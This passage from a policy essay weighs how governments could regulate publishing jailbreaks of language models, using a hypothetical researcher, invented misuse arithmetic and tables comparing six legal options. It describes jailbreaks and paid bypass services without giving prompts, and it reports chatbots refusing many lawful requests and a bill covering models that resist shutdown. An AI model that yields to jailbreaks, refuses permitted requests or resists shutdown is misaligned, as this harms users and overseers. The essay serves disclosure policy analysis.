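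National laws are also hard to enforce against people abroad, such as the developers and suppliers whom Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case. A strict law in one country might silence its own researchers, who publish under their real names, while foreign sellers kept selling. But a provider's patch stops the jailbreak for users in every country, which is a reason to regulate the few companies that run the leading models instead of the many people who post jailbreaks.

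A ban on jailbreaks could also turn private company policy into law. A jailbreak gets around limits that a company chose, so a company such as Larkspur could change what counts as a crime by editing its terms. Companies' terms are also an inconsistent guide to what is harmful. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI), Anthropic and DeepSeek had no terms specifically about intimate images of adults made without their consent, though Anthropic prohibits graphic violence, including sexual violence.

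Chatbots also refuse many lawful requests. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators* describes how The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, tested major chatbots with 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, such as the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% in 2024 and about 25% a year later. Posting a way around those refusals would help people discuss lawful opinions.

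Legislators could avoid much of this by writing their own list of serious harms and ignoring the companies' terms. They would have to update the list occasionally, but they would do so in public.

The last major objection is that secrecy takes pressure off providers. Public embarrassment is one of the few things that makes a slow company act quickly, and if the law keeps jailbreaks from the public, Larkspur can delay the repair. A legal deadline for repairs could replace that pressure, which in ordinary software seems to matter least for severe flaws anyway. But a deadline works only if somebody enforces it, and a law that restricted posts without requiring repairs would remove the existing pressure without replacing it.

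### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how several of these arguments depend on each other:

misuse = attempts per day × days until patch × share for which the jailbreak adds something

The share leaves out attempts where the attacker could have gotten the same help elsewhere. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a few criminals have already found Ines's jailbreak and use it ten times a day, and the share is the same in every case, so only the other two numbers matter.

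| What Ines does | Attempts per day | Days until patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Posts the prompt publicly | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Reports it privately, and Larkspur responds | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Reports it privately, and Larkspur ignores her | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |

The private report does by far the least harm if Larkspur responds. Posting does more harm than silence here because it produces 20 times as many attempts per day, which outweighs the benefit of a faster patch. If Larkspur ignores the report for 120 days, however, posting does less harm than reporting privately. The two do equal harm when a private report takes 100 days to produce a patch.

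The last row favors posting because it assumes that a company that did nothing for 120 days would fix the flaw within five days of a public post. If the fix took more than six days, posting would do more harm. Silence would probably do no better than 1,200 in this case, since a company that ignores its email is unlikely to find the jailbreak by itself on day 60.

Outsiders don't know any of these inputs. Providers could estimate the number of attempts from their logs, but they rarely publish these counts or their repair times. Nobody has measured how much a typical post increases misuse. The starting figure of ten is also a guess. If nobody else has found the jailbreak, the true figure is zero, and withholding it does no harm until somebody else finds it. The search costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that others will soon find most jailbreaks of weak models but perhaps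 not those of strong ones.

The share of attempts in which the jailbreak adds something may be the hardest number to estimate, and it can differ between criminals and everyone else. Suppose it is half for criminals but only a tenth for others, because most people who copy the jailbreak just want to try it out. Silence then leads to 300 such attempts and a private report to 75. After a public post, the ten criminal attempts a day count for 5 and the other 190 count for 19, which makes 120 over five days, so posting does less harm than silence under these assumptions.

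The calculation also gives every attempt equal weight, although one that helps someone make a biological weapon could do more harm than a million phishing emails. It leaves out other companies' models, where the same prompt may still work after Larkspur's patch.

### Six options and four test posts

Legislators have at least six options: rely on existing law, have platforms take jailbreaks down, put duties on providers and protect researchers, impose a temporary embargo on severe jailbreaks, make it an offence to supply jailbreaks with criminal intent, or ban publication altogether. Four posts help show how these options differ in practice.

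Some research papers on jailbreaks omit their prompts. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues does this, and they consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of open-weight models, also withholds its prompts because releasing them would amount to publishing "a tested jailbreak catalog". It describes the method in enough detail for other researchers to rebuild the study.

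Another post explains a trick that makes a polite model swear. The third contains a free, working, universal prompt that gets a leading closed model to answer questions about chemical and biological weapons. The last advertises a paid bypass service to people who want malware. This example is realistic because ZeroFox reported similar offers on Telegram.

| Option | Paper without prompts | Swearing trick | Universal weapons prompt | Paid bypass service |
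|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Lawful | Lawful | Often lawful if the poster has no criminal purpose; riskier in Britain | Usually illegal |
| Platform takedown | Should stay up, but a crude filter might remove it | Depends on the platform's rules | Removed | Removed, but likely to reappear elsewhere |
| Provider duties and safe harbour | Protected | No duty to repair | Urgent repair; early posting forfeits the safe harbour | No protection for the seller |
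| Time-limited embargo | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful only after the embargo | Illegal during the embargo, and usually afterwards under other laws |
| Supply with criminal intent | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful without that intent | Illegal |
| General ban | Uncertain if the ban covers descriptions | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

### Existing law and platform takedown

Relying on existing law avoids new restrictions on speech, and prosecutors in many countries can already charge the people running the paid service. But the law is unclear about jailbreaks posted for free, and that uncertainty may deter cautious researchers without stopping careless posters. Relying on existing law also gives Larkspur no new reason to fix anything. This option is best if public posts rarely add much to crime, which the published cases neither establish nor refute.

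A large platform can act faster than a court, removing a prompt that elicits weapons instructions within minutes. That may keep the prompt from most novices until the model is patched. But moderators can't easily test prompts. If a statute punishes platforms for leaving dangerous jailbreaks up but not for removing harmless ones, their safest policy is to also delete prompts that only make a model swear, and perhaps research papers on jailbreaks.

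Takedown may also slow repairs by hiding the jailbreak from other companies and outside researchers. A statute could reduce this delay by requiring platforms to send a copy to the affected providers before removing a post. It could also require platforms to give the poster a reason and an appeal, and to restore the post after the jailbreak is patched. Even then, the rule would have little effect on small sites and encrypted groups.

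### Duties on providers, with a safe harbour

Under this option, Larkspur would have to accept jailbreak reports from anyone, acknowledge them within a few days and repair severe flaws by a deadline. It would also publish how many reports it received and how long the repairs took. Ines could keep her right to describe the flaw, whatever the company's bounty terms said.

Technology companies already face legal deadlines. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, lists the reporting periods of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days that took effect under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act on September 11, 2026. Those deadlines are for telling the authorities about vulnerabilities and incidents. A deadline for repairing a jailbreak is harder to write because a determined user may always find another variant. A workable rule might require the provider to block the reported prompt and most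 of a set of automatically reworded copies, and to report how many additional harmless requests it blocks as a result. Without that reporting requirement, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse whole subjects.

Current proposals in Congress wouldn't fill this gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would give companies 15 days to report serious incidents. These include a model resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage (Thubron, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*). A jailbreak that nobody has yet used for harm would apparently not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that rules that confuse them may be too broad or too narrow to be useful. The Forum is an industry body commenting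 on its own regulation, but its warning is a good reason to write the duty on jailbreaks separately.

Accepting reports from everyone takes work. Two British agencies welcomed bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses but warned that sorting and managing the reports could be expensive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They recommended a clear scope and reports that staff can easily track and reproduce. Legislators could exempt small companies with a size threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would apply only to firms that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology it covers.

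Larkspur would have an incentive to grade every jailbreak as minor to escape the short deadlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert review disputed grades. If a company's leaders overruled the expert, the decision would appear in its published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to adopt this voluntarily, but a statute could require it.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour for people who find flaws in AI systems. A legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would keep companies from closing their accounts. Because companies might favour friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a research account, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

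The proposal asked companies to make these commitments voluntarily. A statute could also bind prosecutors and cover tests on several companies' models. In return, Ines might have to report promptly, generate no more dangerous material than she needed as proof, and keep the working prompt private until the repair deadline. She could still post it earlier, but she would lose the statute's protection and have to rely on ordinary law. Many researchers would probably accept those terms and wait, and nobody would go to prison merely for refusing to wait.

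This option is the most promising for closed models. It barely burdens speech, directly targets patching, and covers only a few large companies, which regulators can find. But it does little about the paid service or about open-weight models that nobody can patch after release.

### A time-limited embargo

An embargo would make it compulsory to delay publishing the most dangerous jailbreaks. Someone who found a universal weapons prompt would have to report it and could not publish the working text for, say, 30 days or until there was an effective patch, whichever came first. General descriptions and public warnings would stay legal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want a limited embargo, but as a condition of using an independent clearing house rather than a law that covers everyone.

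In the earlier calculation, an embargo results in 150 attempts if Larkspur responds within 15 days. If Larkspur does nothing and Ines posts the prompt on day 30, there are 300 attempts during the embargo and 1,000 afterwards, and the total of 1,300 is worse than if she had posted at once. On these numbers, the embargo is better than immediate posting only if Larkspur responds more than about a quarter of the time.

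An embargo should require the company to fix the flaw, and it should end early if the company doesn't respond. It should also define which jailbreaks it covers in terms that Ines can apply herself. A rule covering jailbreaks that produce detailed help with biological weapons across many questions is fairly clear, although she may lack the expertise to tell whether the answers are correct. A rule covering "high-severity" cyber jailbreaks would be much less clear, because severity depends on which other tools are available at the time.

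An embargo binds identifiable researchers far better than anonymous posters. It might still be worthwhile for the weapons prompt, since even a short delay could keep the prompt from someone who would use it once. It is much harder to justify for jailbreaks that help with ordinary cybercrime.

### An offence of supply with criminal intent

This offence would punish people who supply a jailbreak in order to help others commit crimes. It would cover the paid service that advertises malware but not Ines, provided prosecutors can't infer intent merely from her knowledge that some readers might be criminals. In Germany and some other countries, it could also clarify that a text prompt counts as a tool.

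The burden on speech is low, but the benefit may be too, because other laws already cover much of the same conduct and many sellers live abroad. Before making arrests, investigators could buy access to a service and give its jailbreak to the AI provider so that it can fix the flaw. The offence wouldn't cover someone who posts the universal weapons prompt out of vanity. A separate rule for recklessness could, but it would have to apply only to extreme harms, or it would in effect be a general ban.

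### A general ban

A general ban seems simple because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove the poster's intent or the jailbreak's danger. For the same reason, it would treat a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear the same as one that produces instructions for making weapons. It would also make criminals of many hobbyists. Prosecutors would have to choose a few to charge, and might choose those who had annoyed a powerful company.

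The ban might reduce casual misuse, since many people who post jailbreaks do it only once and for fun. It would also deprive providers of free warnings and leave the public with little evidence about safeguards except the companies' own. Exceptions for research and journalism would help, but legislators would have to define who counts as a researcher or a journalist. A ban with enough exceptions to protect Ines would be close to the narrower offence.

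The following ratings for the six options are judgements, since no country has tried most of them on jailbreaks.

| Option | Clarity | Harm prevented | Burden on speech | Enforceability | Effect on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Good for sales, poor for free posts | Little beyond today | Low, with some chill from uncertainty | Fair against sellers | None |
| Platform takedown | Poor without specific rules | Some casual misuse | Moderate to high | Good on large platforms only | Slightly negative |
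| Provider duties and safe harbour | Fair; good if the law defines an adequate repair | Probably the most for closed models | Very low | Good | Strongly positive |
| Time-limited embargo | Fair for weapons, poor for cyberattacks | Possibly large in rare cases | Moderate but temporary | Poor against anonymous posters | Positive only with a duty to repair |
| Supply with criminal intent | Good | Some, mainly from sellers | Low | Fair | Small |
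| General ban | Poor | Some casual misuse | Very high | Poor | Negative |

### Should the government grade jailbreaks?

Both an embargo and a repair deadline need someone to decide which jailbreaks are severe. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this as part of a process for testing jailbreaks and authorising their disclosure. The two agencies would also meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

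The grade would guide the government's response. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch. More serious ones could lead to broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, withdrawal of the model. CNAS also suggests helping likely targets strengthen their own defences, which would also protect them from attackers who use other tools.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar clearing house two years earlier. It would collect evidence of dangerous AI capabilities through voluntary or mandatory reports and pass the important findings to people who could defend against them. CNAS's version would also give officials a say in when the public finds out.

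A standing process would probably have worked better than the improvised decisions of June 2026. Government specialists can compare models from competing companies, and they have no product to protect. But officials can misjudge severity, and the security experts who opposed the Fable 5 controls believed officials had done so in that case. Officials can also be slow. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that a presidential order had already provided for a clearing house to review new models, but the government had not yet set it up when Anthropic released Fable 5.

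Secrecy is another difficulty. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating models' cyber risks but doesn't plan to publish the details. There may be good reasons to hide the tests from attackers, but a researcher who could face a penalty would need to know at least the criteria.

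Many Americans would distrust such power. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. The conflict of interest would be greatest if Ines found a jailbreak in a model that the government used.

CNAS doesn't specify what would happen to someone who published without authorisation. A penalty would make this a licensing system, which American courts would view with great suspicion. The agencies could instead offer Ines an optional review. If they graded her jailbreak as low, or failed to answer within 20 days, she could publish with legal protection. To get a longer delay, they would have to persuade a judge, and Ines could see and challenge their evidence.
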